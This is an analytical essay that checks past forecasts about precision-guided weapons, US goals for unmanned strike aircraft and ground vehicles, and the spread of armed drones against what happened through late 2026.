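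Krepinevich's forecast holds up well on speed for American air forces, which passed the halfway mark in 2001, and Libya falls just inside his window. Westmoreland's forecast does not hold up, because in 1991, twelve years after his deadline, the list of targets for each day's air attacks still took several days to prepare and had to be flown to the Navy's carriers. The nearest thing to his "almost instantaneous" strike came on 7 April 2003, when a B-1 bomber hit a building in Baghdad 12 minutes after commanders decided to attack. If that single case counts as success, his forecast took 34 years to come true instead of ten, a slip ratio of 3.4. The Army, which was the subject of his forecast, was further behind than the Air Force, and its artillery was only beginning to fire guided rounds.

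### Why laser-guided bombs waited

A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with a kit that steers it towards a spot of laser light, which a crew member holds on the target. In the first combat trial, from May to August 1968 during the Vietnam War, more than half of 76 bombs scored direct hits. In the same war, F-105 pilots dive-bombing heavily defended targets dropped only half of their unguided bombs within 500 feet of the target.

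The Thanh Hoa bridge carried most of the supplies moving south from Hanoi. American aircraft flew about 870 sorties against it between 1965 and 1968 and lost eleven planes, but no span fell. On 13 May 1972, fourteen F-4s attacked it with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones, knocked a span off its support and stopped rail traffic for the rest of the year. Laser-guided bombs were by any measure ready for use, yet they made up at most a third of one percent of the tonnage American aircraft dropped in the war. The Air Force did not commit itself to guided bombs until after the Gulf War, 19 years after the strike.

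Watts gives several reasons for the delay. Laser guidance needs clear air, and the Air Force was preparing to fight in central Europe. General John Vogt had relied on laser-guided bombs when he ran much of the air war in 1972, but as commander in Europe three years later he called them unsuitable for a place that had darkness or very bad weather for nine months of the year. Weather had also limited their use over North Vietnam, where the sky was clear enough for lasers for only one eight-hour period during an eleven-day bombing campaign in December 1972. Equipment was short as well. In 1972 Vogt had six of the pods that let a crew keep the laser on a defended target while manoeuvring, and two were lost in July. In 1991 more than a hundred aircraft could do this.

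The Air Force also believed it had a cheaper alternative to guided bombs. The F-16's bombing computer was so accurate on training ranges that many officers thought unguided bombs dropped from the aircraft were nearly as good as guided ones. The computer's error is an angle, so the miss grows with distance. In a 45-degree dive, an aiming error of five thousandths of a radian makes a bomb miss by about 25 feet when released at 3,500 feet, and by about 127 feet when released at 18,000 feet. Over Iraq, pilots often had to release from the greater height to stay above anti-aircraft fire, and many of their targets survived.

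Pilots also had reason not to welcome the bombs, because squadrons ranked them largely by how well they dive-bombed, a skill that laser guidance made less valuable. Generals preferred to spend money on aircraft. Watts admits that even together these causes are not a fully satisfying explanation.

Watts is more convincing when he compares the Air Force with other parts of the American military. The Navy's submariners switched to homing torpedoes in the 1940s because a torpedo running straight at a fixed depth had almost no chance of hitting a submerged submarine, which could turn, climb and dive. Tank crews still use guns because a shell crosses three kilometres in about two seconds, too fast for another tank to get out of the way. Watts's rule is that a force adopts guided weapons early when its targets are hard to hit and its old weapons cannot do the job. Bridges don't move, so an air force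 could easily postpone guided bombs and send more aircraft with more unguided ones, however many planes it lost.

### What satellite guidance changed

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) ended this reluctance. It is a tail kit that uses motion sensors and GPS to steer an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates. It needs no laser or view of the target, and the aircraft can turn away as soon as it has released the bomb. Northrop and Boeing had worked on kits with motion sensors alone since the early 1980s, and the Air Force tested one successfully in 1989, but neither the Air Force nor the Navy turned it into a weapon. On the second day of the Gulf War, 22 of the 42 laser-guided bombs that F-117 stealth aircraft dropped missed because of the weather. The two services merged their projects in 1991. JDAM entered service in December 1998, and B-2 bombers dropped it on Serbia a few months later.

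A complete 2,000-pound JDAM cost about $33,000, more than the $24,000 of a comparable laser-guided bomb, although people often credit JDAM's success to its low price. It was cheap only compared with other weapons that worked through cloud, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile at nearly $2 million. The kit made accuracy in bad weather affordable, which removed the strongest technical objection to relying on guided bombs. Of the 12,001 guided weapons that American forces used in the first 176 days in Afghanistan, 57% were JDAMs and 41% were laser-guided bombs.

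Planners underestimated how many guidance kits they would want, as they had with GPS receivers. The original programme was for 89,065 kits, and by 2006 it had grown to 199,994. When the war began in Afghanistan against the Taliban, who had hardly any air defences, the Pentagon had about 11,500 kits and was using them up faster than Boeing made them. Officials feared running out by the spring, so they paid for a second production line.

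Some units had precision-guided munitions but could not use them well. In the opening months of the war in Afghanistan, about half the laser-guided bombs that Navy aircraft dropped on air defence targets missed, partly because the crews had trained little with them and partly because the F/A-18C's targeting pod was poor.

### Rivals caught up later, and closer to home

Krepinevich predicted in 1992 that the United States could not keep its near-monopoly for long. He judged that Japan and Germany, or the European Union, already had the money and technology to compete, and that France, Russia and China might compete fully within twenty years. Fifteen years later, Watts found that reconnaissance-strike complexes had hardly spread beyond the United States, judged by the ability to hit targets anywhere in the world at short notice. Laser-guided bombs themselves had spread, and Britain and Saudi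 Arabia both dropped them in 1991. The satellites, stealth bombers and radar aircraft used to direct such bombs to their targets were much more expensive. No other country had bought the full set, and the U.S. allies on Krepinevich's list had little reason to.

His forecast of how weaker enemies would respond was much better. He thought the most formidable threat of the next ten to twenty years would be a "Streetfighter State", which would avoid open battle, hide its forces among civilians, use cheap missiles and terrorism, and drag the war out. Watts described much the same pattern in 2007, writing that American superiority had pushed opponents towards nuclear weapons or insurgency. He called this result unintended and unexpected, although the 1992 assessment had largely anticipated it.

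Watts also predicted that the United States would remain the only country able to afford a global precision-strike system for another decade or two, while China would build enough of one to keep American forces at a distance. That has held up so far. China completed a satellite navigation system with worldwide coverage in 2020 and has missiles that threaten ships and bases across the western Pacific, but no country other than the United States can strike as quickly and precisely worldwide. Watts was less accurate about Iran, which he thought could not possibly compete in long-range precision strike. In January 2020, Iranian ballistic missiles hit individual buildings at the Ain al-Asad air base in Iraq, which American troops were using. Iran still could not compete worldwide, but it did not need a global system to hit a base in its own region.

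The forecast that rivals would soon have equivalent systems was wrong for global systems and came true later than predicted for regional ones. Joint Vision 2020 made the safer prediction that rivals would adapt and buy much of the same technology. Its prediction of U.S. dominance held up less well. In February 2020, after bombing the Taliban for 18 years, the United States signed an agreement with them to withdraw from Afghanistan.

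### Jamming, stocks and shells in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began the first long war in which each side had guided weapons and could interfere with the other's. GPS signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so nearby jammers can drown them out. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it and about 6% six weeks later. Krepinevich had predicted in 1992 that electronic countermeasures would erode the advantage of precision weapons and that attackers would look for counter-countermeasures. Russia did so, fitting Soviet-era bombs with wings and satellite guidance that resists jamming. Ukrainian officials said it dropped about 40,000 of them in 2024.

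The war also returned unguided artillery to the centre of military planning. In early 2024 NATO officials estimated that Russia was firing about 10,000 shells a day and Ukraine about 2,000, nearly all of them unguided. Part of the reason is that a guided shell's electronics have to survive an acceleration of about 20,000 times gravity in the gun barrel, while a bomb rarely experiences ten times gravity, so guided shells are harder to make and far more expensive. The US Army had already run into this difficulty with its laser-guided shell, Copperhead. In one 1991 trial in the Gulf, every round fell short and skidded past the target.

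Western stocks of both guided and unguided munitions were small. The US Army made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month before the war and set a target of 100,000 by the end of 2025, but in mid-2025 it was making about 40,000. Guided weapons take longer to replace. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported in January 2023 that American forces in its war games over Taiwan typically ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles in less than a week. Rich air forces also limit their use of guided weapons. American intelligence estimated in December 2023 that 40 to 45% of the munitions Israel had dropped on Gaza were unguided, so not every later campaign matched the 100% guided share reached in Libya.

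Small drones that an operator steers into a target are also guided weapons. They cost a few hundred dollars each and have taken over much of the artillery's work in Ukraine. Forecasters in the 1990s expected precision weapons to be expensive missiles that depended on satellites and large radar aircraft, and hardly any expected them to become this cheap.

### Whether war itself changed

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, has long disputed the idea that precision weapons revolutionised war. He argues that firepower has been devastating to troops in the open since about 1918, and that armies have survived it by spreading out, taking cover and hiding. On this view, better weapons mostly hurt forces that do these things badly, as Iraq's did in 1991. His best evidence comes from Operation Anaconda, a battle in Afghanistan in March 2002. American forces searched an area about ten kilometres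 square with every available sensor and still found fewer than half of al-Qaeda's positions before soldiers ran into them. In 2023 he applied the argument to Ukraine, where he found that tank losses were heavy but in line with those of the two world wars.

Krepinevich conceded part of this case in a 2003 review in Issues in Science and Technology. He observed that the Iraqi army's equipment and methods would have been familiar to the Germans of 1940, and that air power directed by a few American advisers had stopped a stronger enemy, the North Vietnamese army, in 1972. He concluded that the revolution was unfinished because nobody had tested the new weapons against a capable opponent. O'Hanlon was also sceptical of a general revolution.

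Watts replies that nearly all munitions missed for most of the twentieth century, and commanders made up for it with quantity. Once most of them hit, one aircraft could attack several targets in a single flight, whereas destroying one target used to take several flights. An army that has to stay dispersed and under cover to avoid such weapons also finds it hard to mass for an attack. Biddle and Watts disagree less about the weapons than about which opponent to measure them against. Iraq's tanks in 2003 were easy to find, unlike al-Qaeda's positions in 2002.

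The war in Ukraine is evidence against the boldest early forecasts. Soviet theorists thought conventional strikes could decide a war, and Krepinevich thought attackers might strike a country's vital targets without first defeating its forces. Russia fired more than a hundred missiles at Ukraine in the opening hours of the invasion, but the government and most of the air force survived, and the war settled into fighting along a long, slow-moving front. Both forecasts depended on attackers knowing where the important targets were, and Russia's information was often out of date.

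Watts never settled whether to call the change a revolution. He began his research in 2003 expecting to describe how guided weapons had altered war since the late 1980s, but ended up tracing them back to the homing torpedoes and radio-guided bombs of 1943. He admitted that a revolution that had already lasted sixty years could just as well be called evolution.

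## The US goal of making one third of strike aircraft and ground vehicles unmanned

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2001, which Congress passed in October 2000, set two goals for unmanned weapons. The first was for unmanned aircraft to make up a third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" by 2010, according to *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a post on Military.com. The second was for a third of operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

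The armed forces missed both goals. In 2010 their only unmanned aircraft of the kind Congress had in mind were two Navy demonstrators, and in 2015 Army units had no unmanned combat vehicles. The Pentagon's stock of drones grew from 167 in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010, far more than anyone had planned, but nearly all of them were for surveillance.

### A senator's number

The goals came largely from John Warner, a Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In 1999 NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and Warner thought the American public would no longer accept casualties on the scale of earlier wars. He also had reason to think the services needed pushing. In 1996 the House Armed Services Committee had supported legislation directing the Pentagon to arm two of its surveillance drones, the Predator and the Hunter, but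 the Pentagon opposed it. This account comes from the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), which adds that the aircraft goal looked very challenging in 2000 because the Pentagon had no unmanned deep-strike aircraft.

The services' own schedules implied that they would miss the 2010 goal. Boeing was building an experimental combat drone, the X-45, for the Air Force and DARPA, and the Navy had a separate project for a drone that could fly from aircraft carriers. As of 2001, both projects were due to start full engineering development, the stage before production, in 2008. That left two years to finish a design, test it and buy a fleet. The Air Force had about 160 bombers, so even if only bombers counted as deep-strike aircraft, it would have needed to add about 80 combat drones by 2010. The programmes were due to have at most a first usable capability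 by then.

### The combat drones that never reached a squadron

In 2003 the Pentagon merged the two projects into the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS). Flight tests went well. The X-45A first flew in 2002 and released a guided bomb in 2004. But the services' requirements kept growing. The Congressional Research Service describes J-UCAS as a relatively modest aircraft that grew into a large, long-range one with a heavy payload and a correspondingly high price. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2006, four years before the deadline it was supposed to meet.

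Half a year before the cancellation, in August 2005, the Pentagon had published its most ambitious forecast for drones. It had issued roadmaps for unmanned aircraft in 2001 and 2002, and the third was the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005). Its timetable of missions that drones would supplement or take over, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) reproduces, can be set against events:

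| Window | Missions for drones | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–10 | Relaying communications | Done, by Global Hawk surveillance drones, at about the end of the window |
| 2005–10 | Attacking air defences, with J-UCAS replacing the EA-6B jamming aircraft | The Navy replaced the EA-6B with a crewed jet |
| 2010–15 | Collecting signals intelligence | Done, by Global Hawks |
| 2010–15 | Maritime patrol | The Navy's Triton drone reached initial capability in 2023 |
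| 2010–15 | Penetrating strike, with J-UCAS | None in service |
| 2015–20 | Aerial refuelling | The Navy's tanker drone has not entered service |
| 2015–20 | Combined strike and attack on air defences | None in service |
| 2020–25 | Surveillance and battle management, replacing the E-3 and E-8 radar planes | The E-8 retired in 2023 without a drone to replace it, and crews still fly the E-3 |
| 2020–25 | Air combat, replacing the F-15, F-16 and Navy fighters | In testing |
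| 2025–30 | Airlift; all the missions of the F-22 and F/A-18E/F | Not yet due, though the Air Force ordered a crewed successor to the F-22 in 2025 |

Drones were due to take on nine missions by 2025. They took on two roughly on time and one about eight years late, and all three consist of gathering or relaying information. Drones have taken over none of the missions that involve firing weapons at a defended enemy, which matches the gap Kott and Perconti found between information technologies and physical ones.

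Dyke Weatherington, the deputy head of the Pentagon's drone planning task force, told reporters that the roadmap was "not a budget document" and did not direct anyone to do anything. The timetable is therefore better read as a forecast of what would be technically available than as a promise to buy it. Even so, the Air Force was openly doubtful. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior procurement officer, said the service's analysis favoured putting a pilot in any aircraft "big enough to hold a man". He judged that the need for secure data links cancelled out the weight and cost saved by removing cockpit displays and an ejection seat. General John Jumper, the outgoing chief of staff, expected drones to do long-range strike but wanted proof before he gave them air combat.

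The roadmap based its fighter dates partly on extrapolations of computing power. It put the human brain at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 100 trillion instructions per second, and expected a processor of that speed to cost about $10,000 by 2030, which would make an artificial pilot affordable. A video game graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000 performs roughly 100 trillion simple calculations per second, although calculations and instructions are not strictly equivalent. Processors therefore reached that speed earlier and at a lower price than forecast, but the fighter that was supposed to follow did not arrive.

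### Forty-five percent of what?

The Department of Defense's 2006 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* went further than Congress had, stating that "Approximately 45% of the future long-range strike force will be unmanned." The statement has no date, but it directly follows an Air Force goal to increase long-range strike capability by 50%, and the part that can penetrate defences fivefold, by 2025. The review also called for a new penetrating strike aircraft by 2018.

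Pentagon officials attached little importance to the 45% figure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reported the view of Ryan Henry, the Pentagon policy official who presented the review, that many of its numerical goals were "grudgingly included" because of discomfort about giving specific figures. The magazine also described the goal as 45% of long-range strike *missions*, while the review gives 45% of the *force*. A few drones that flew constantly could carry out 45% of the missions while making up much less than 45% of the force. In July 2006, five months after the review came out, *Unmanned Combat Air Systems* (Weatherington 2006) still listed the new aircraft as "manned, unmanned, or optionally manned".

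Defence Secretary Robert Gates stopped work on the new bomber in 2009. Its successor, the B-21, first flew in November 2023, with a crew. At the end of 2025 every Air Force bomber had a crew, so the unmanned share of the long-range strike force was zero, unless the force included secret unmanned aircraft.

The Navy continued its effort for longer. Under the review, it was to develop a longer-range combat drone that could fly from carriers. Weatherington's briefing lists $1.83 billion for this between 2007 and 2011, and a demonstration of catapult launches and arrested landings in fiscal 2011. The X-47B landed on a carrier in July 2013, about two years late, a modest delay for the first aircraft of its kind. But the Navy could not decide whether the operational aircraft should be mainly for surveillance or for attack. In 2016 it dropped both options and asked for a tanker to refuel crewed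 jets.

The armed forces missed the 2010 goal if "deep strike" has its ordinary meaning, which in 2000 was attacking targets far behind a capable enemy's defences. By that meaning the unmanned share was zero, since a Predator cruises at about the speed of a car on a motorway and has no protection against a modern air defence system. A generous scorer could still argue that the goal was met by counting the 161 Predators and 54 Reapers listed by the Congressional Research Service. Both types can carry missiles, though not every Predator did. Those 215 drones make up 57% of a total that includes about 160 bombers, and 36% if the total also includes the Air Force's roughly 220 F-15E strike fighters.

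### Combat drones in late 2026

The Air Force is now buying collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), jet drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from them. These aircraft fit the roadmap's entry for air combat. In April 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, told Congress that he expected "over 100 on order or delivered" in the first batch, and perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 in the long term, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*.

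In June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44. The Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes a plan for more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September the goal had grown to at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In USAF's Plans* (Trevithick, 2026).

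No combat squadron has collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) yet. General Atomics delivered an FQ-42 to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for testing in September, according to *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* (Stassis, 2026). Stassis also reported that CCAs flew in formation for the first time in November. By 1 December, a CCA over the Mojave Desert had launched a missile from its internal weapons bay for the first time, at a virtual target, according to Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

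The programme is much further along than J-UCAS ever was, because companies have orders for production aircraft. The planned quantities are less certain, since going from about 150 aircraft at the end of the decade to 500 in 2032 would mean delivering some 350 in two or three years. The Air Force has roughly 2,000 crewed fighters and attack aircraft. If it kept them all, 500 CCAs would make up 20% of the combined fleet and 1,000 would make up one third. With 1,000, the service would have reached Warner's proportion more than twenty years late and with a different kind of aircraft.

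### From 5% to 41% of the fleet

While the combat drones stalled, the Pentagon bought many other drones. According to a January 2012 report by the Congressional Research Service, drones had grown from 5% of all US military aircraft in 2005 to 41%.

Many newspapers and websites reported that drones made up 31% of the fleet, or "almost one in three". But the numbers they quoted from the report, 7,494 drones and 10,767 crewed aircraft, give a share of 41%. The report's text has 7,454 drones, and the rows of its table add up to 7,474, but these totals also give 41%. Leaving out some types of drone does not produce 31% either. Without the Raven, a surveillance drone that weighs about four pounds, the share drops to 16%. The 31% most likely came from a one-digit error, since it is the share left for drones if crewed aircraft are 69% of the fleet instead of 59%.

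The 41% is correct but easy to misread, because 72% of the drones (5,346) are Ravens, which soldiers launch by throwing. The Predators, Reapers, Gray Eagles (the Army's version of the Predator) and Global Hawks that most people picture number 266, about 1.5% of all military aircraft. In fiscal 2011, drones received 8% of the funds for buying military aircraft and crewed aircraft received 92%. That calculation excludes the small drones that make up most of the count, but they are so cheap that including them would change little.

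Weatherington's 2006 figures show the same pattern. Between 2002 and 2006 the number of drones rose almost eighteenfold, from 167 to 2,962, while yearly spending on developing and buying them roughly doubled, from $763 million to $1,627 million. A forecast in 2000 that one third of American military aircraft would be unmanned within about a decade would have been right. But it would have been badly wrong to predict that the Pentagon would move a third of its aircraft budget to drones, or that drones would make up a third of the aircraft that attack defended targets.

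### Future Combat Systems

The Army planned to get its unmanned ground vehicles through Future Combat Systems (FCS), the largest modernisation programme in its history. In 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, said he wanted to be able to deploy a combat brigade anywhere in the world within four days. An Abrams tank, at about 70 tons, was too heavy for that, so the new vehicles had to weigh around 20. The Army planned eighteen kinds of crewed vehicle, drone, ground robot, sensor and missile launcher, all joined by one network. The network was meant to let crews survive behind thinner armour by showing them the enemy first. The robots included a small one for searching buildings, a 2.5-ton carrier and an Armed Robotic Vehicle with a cannon, the closest thing in the programme to an unmanned tank.

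When development began in May 2003, the Army promised a first operational brigade by the end of 2010. A year later it moved the date to 2014, and later to 2015. The estimated cost rose from about $92 billion to more than $160 billion. In 2007, to save money, the Army put off the Armed Robotic Vehicle.

The Army had no plan that would have met Congress's goal of one third by 2015, and FCS could not have met it even on its first schedule. The Army intended to equip 15 brigades with FCS, which was 21% of the 70 combat brigades planned in the 2006 defence review (42 in the regular Army and 28 in the National Guard). Most of the fighting vehicles in those 15 brigades would still have had crews.

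Gates ended the vehicle programme in April 2009, after the Army had spent about $19 billion on FCS. He objected mainly that the designers had relied on information to make up for thin armour, while roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan were destroying lightly armoured vehicles whose crews had no enemy in sight. The Army continued developing a few of the robots for a time and cancelled the last armed one in 2011.

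Christopher Pernin and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that works mainly for the US government, traced much of the failure to choices that Army leaders made before engineering started (*Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program*, 2012). The leaders fixed the concept and the date first. The war games that supported the idea assumed that the network and sensors would work, so the results could show how useful such a force would be but not whether anyone could build it. The Army then wrote very detailed requirements for systems that all depended on one another, and many of the technologies were immature. GAO reported in 2005, nearly two years into development, that only one of more than fifty critical technologies was mature.

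These findings largely explain why managers stayed optimistic. When one part fell short, they could say another would compensate, and nobody could disprove this because that part was unfinished too. For example, if a vehicle's armour was too thin, they could say the network would keep it out of danger. The Army had also handed much of the management to two contractors, Boeing and SAIC, and had too few engineers of its own to check what they reported.

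In 2015, the year of the deadline, the Army conceded that the goal for ground vehicles had been too costly and too technically difficult. It still has no unmanned combat vehicle in regular service.

### The robots that soldiers did adopt

The Army acquired thousands of ground robots during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they were not the kind Congress had asked for. Bomb-disposal teams used small tracked robots with cameras and an arm to inspect and destroy roadside bombs, while an operator steered from a safe distance. P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), counted no such robots with the force that invaded Iraq in 2003, about 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 at the end of 2005 and more than twice that a year later.

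The Army also sent three robots armed with machine guns, called SWORDS, to Iraq in 2007, and they never fired in combat. SWORDS was a modified bomb-disposal robot, so the mechanical change was small, but commanders were not willing to let it shoot people.

### Why surveillance drones outran the plans

Pressure from Congress cannot explain why surveillance drones fared better than unmanned strike aircraft and combat vehicles, because Congress pushed harder for the latter. It set a numerical target and a deadline for strike aircraft and combat vehicles, but not for surveillance drones. In the authorization act for fiscal 2007, it also told the Pentagon to prefer unmanned systems in every new programme and required any office that wanted a crewed system to certify that an unmanned one could not do the job. The new bomber and fighter that followed nevertheless both have cockpits.

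Demand from commanders explains much more. In a poll cited in the 2005 roadmap, the staffs of the regional commands ranked reconnaissance first among the missions for which they wanted drones. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were largely a matter of finding a few people among many civilians, and a drone could watch one house all day. Emergency wartime funds let commanders order drones without going through normal procurement, and units tested new models during operations. In the 2006 review the Pentagon planned to nearly double drone coverage. The Air Force went from about a dozen round-the-clock patrols in 2007 to about 60 in 2012, though somewhat reluctantly. Gates complained in 2008 that getting more surveillance aircraft to the front had been like "pulling teeth".

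The drones were also nearly ready when the wars began. *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013), a study for the Pentagon, attributes the expansion to fairly cheap aircraft, many of them developed from existing demonstrators, that flew where the enemy had no serious air defences. These conditions made early unreliability tolerable. In 2005 Predators had 20 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, against 4.1 for the F-16. By 2009 the Predator's rate had fallen to 7.5. Each crash cost about $4 million to $5 million but did not kill a pilot, so an air force could learn from its accidents. J-UCAS had no similar chance to improve in use, because it was meant to attack a major power's air defences, and by 2006 each aircraft would have been too expensive to lose.

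Surveillance drones also had little competition. An unarmed Predator could stay up for 24 hours, longer than a pilot can fly a small aircraft alone, and platoons that received the Raven had previously had no aircraft of their own. This is close to the rule Watts drew from guided weapons, that a force adopts a new technology early when its old equipment cannot do the job. The bomb-disposal robot also fits the rule, since the alternative was a person in a padded suit. A combat drone, however, had to do better than an F-35 or a B-2 at a mission that crews were already trained and equipped to fly, and officers like Hoffman saw no saving in using one.

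Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, is a useful check on these explanations because it ran into trouble even though commanders wanted it. The Pentagon first planned for each aircraft to carry one main sensor at a time, then asked for two or more, which required bigger wings and a stronger engine. By 2011 the programme was expected to cost $13.9 billion for 66 aircraft, or $211 million each, and it had twice exceeded the cost growth at which the Pentagon must notify Congress. Growing requirements caused many of the same problems for Global Hawk as for J-UCAS, but wartime demand probably saved Global Hawk.

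Ground vehicles were also held back because driving is harder to automate than flying. Aircraft meet few obstacles, but a vehicle driving cross-country has to tell a bush from a boulder. In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, partly to help meet the 2015 goal. The best entrant covered just over seven miles of a course of about 140. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, which was remarkable progress, but the race did not test them under fire. The bomb-disposal robots avoided the problem of automated driving because a person steered them at walking pace.

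The wars that made surveillance drones indispensable began less than a year after Congress set its goals, and they also helped end FCS. Soldiers facing roadside bombs wanted heavier vehicles, so the Pentagon rushed more than 10,000 mine-resistant trucks, all crewed, to Iraq and Afghanistan.

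## The spread of armed drones and the small-drone war in Ukraine

By the early 2010s the United States was killing suspected militants in several countries with Predator and Reaper drones, and scholars disagreed about how soon other states would do the same. Three of their forecasts are precise enough to test. The sceptics were wrong about how fast large reusable drones would spread but right about many of the drones' limits. Almost nobody forecast the small explosive drones that Ukraine and Russia now make by the million.

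### Three forecasts from 2014 and 2016

In *Armed and Dangerous?*, a RAND study, Davis, McNerney and colleagues counted 23 states that seemed to be developing armed drones in 2014, including eight working on long-range types like the Predator. They predicted that only a few rich and technologically advanced countries would be able to develop long-range drones, while short-range ones would spread because they also had civilian uses. They considered armed drones "not truly transformative", mainly because even air defences from the 1950s could shoot down a Predator. They also thought terrorists who wanted to attack the United States had easier methods, such as suicide bombs.

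The political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, predicted that drone strikes would not proliferate even if drones became cheap. By their figures, a single Reaper or Global Hawk needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, and flying one beyond the horizon also takes satellites. The journal article behind this forecast, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), claimed more narrowly that only "the most advanced and wealthiest countries" could field and exploit drones capable of shifting the global balance of power. In The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) gave the examples of France, which failed for almost 15 years to build a long-range drone and then bought Reapers, and Turkey, which had not managed to copy the Predator. They also argued that armed groups would find mortars and car bombs much better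 value.

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, made separate predictions for six uses of drones. They expected drones to be useful for fighting terrorists and repressing a country's own population, and small drones carrying explosives to appeal to militant groups. They expected little effect on wars between states or on attempts to coerce another government, because air defences would shoot the drones down. They thought surveillance drones might calm border disputes by making surprise attacks harder. Their journal article *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), on which they based these predictions, concluded that drones would rarely be "winning weapons". They limited all of these claims to the drones of the time, and thought later ones might transform war if they became stealthier and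 faster or flew in swarms.

### Counting the armed-drone states

The campaign group Drone Wars UK keeps a list of states with armed medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, the class that includes the Predator. The November 2026 edition, Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), has 54 states and describes when most of them got their drones. Dating each state from the year its first armed drone arrived, or from the year it armed drones it already had, gives these totals:

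| End of | States with armed drones | New states per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | – |
| 2015 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 21 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 47 | 6.5 |
| November 2026 | 53 | about 3 |

The table omits Spain because the list doesn't say when Spain armed its Reapers. The list gives no date for China either, but the table counts it from 2014, when it was already taking export orders. The totals agree well with counts made at the time. Horowitz and colleagues wrote of "almost a dozen" armed states in 2016, when the table would show 13, and Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) put the number at 48 in March 2025.

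The prediction that drone warfare would spread slowly looked sound for several years, and would probably have been judged correct at the end of 2019, when 17 states had armed drones. Over the next five years, 30 more states acquired them. *Drone Proliferation* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the better forecast. It called further spread "inevitable", though it gave no date or number.

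Fewer states have used their drones. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, listed at least eight early in Donald Trump's first term: the United States, Israel, Britain, Pakistan, Nigeria, Iran, Iraq and Turkey. The Drone Wars UK list adds 13 more by November 2026, including France, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Mali and Niger, for a total of 21. A few of these cases, such as Russia's use of large drones, are only probable.

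### Turkey, China and Iran as suppliers

The Gillis' example of Turkey was out of date within months. Turkey's army received its first six Bayraktar TB2 drones in March 2016, tested them over the summer and was using them against Kurdish militants by September.

After 2020, Turkey became the main reason for the rise in countries with armed drones. By Drone Wars UK's count, 33 countries have acquired their first armed drones since the start of 2021, 24 of them from Turkey. China had played this role earlier, supplying the first armed drones of eight of the 16 states that acquired them between 2015 and 2020, including Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. Chinese sales peaked in 2014 and Turkey had overtaken China by 2021, according to CNAS text in UAS Vision's *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation*. The text attributes Turkey's rise to short delivery times and good publicity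 from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them in combat that autumn, possibly with Turkish contractors flying them.

Price mattered too. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million per aircraft. Canada's $1.8 billion contract for 11 American SkyGuardians, including ground stations and initial weapons, comes to about $164 million per aircraft.

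Iran has sold few drones of this class, mainly to Ethiopia and Russia. Its Shahed, a one-way drone that flies into its target, has had far more influence. Russia first bought Shaheds and now builds them itself. The list leaves out one-way drones, so it shows almost nothing of Iran's main contribution.

All three forecasts underestimated exports. RAND was roughly right about who could build long-range drones, since only five of the eight developers it identified (China, Iran, Russia, Turkey and the United States) have put their own armed types into service. India abandoned its project in January 2024 after more than a decade. But countries without an aircraft industry can get armed drones from Turkey, which also trains the crews.

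### What survived of the sceptical case

The claim about air defences has held up best. Ukraine used its TB2s heavily against advancing Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion, while Russian air defences were disorganised. Observers confirmed that at least eight TB2s were lost, and sightings of them almost stopped after August. American officials and Ukrainian pilots argued against sending Reapers because they expected Russia to shoot them down.

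The Gillis were also right that owning a drone doesn't mean being able to fight with it. By an American military estimate, only one of Iraq's Chinese drones still worked in 2019. Jordan was so disappointed with its six that it put them up for sale, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs mainly for prestige. In Somalia and Libya, foreigners probably operate the drones.

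Horowitz and colleagues were largely right about whom armed drones would be used against. Most of the newer users have attacked insurgents or separatists, often killing civilians as well. In April 2026 a Nigerian air force strike killed at least 100 civilians, according to local and human rights organisations.

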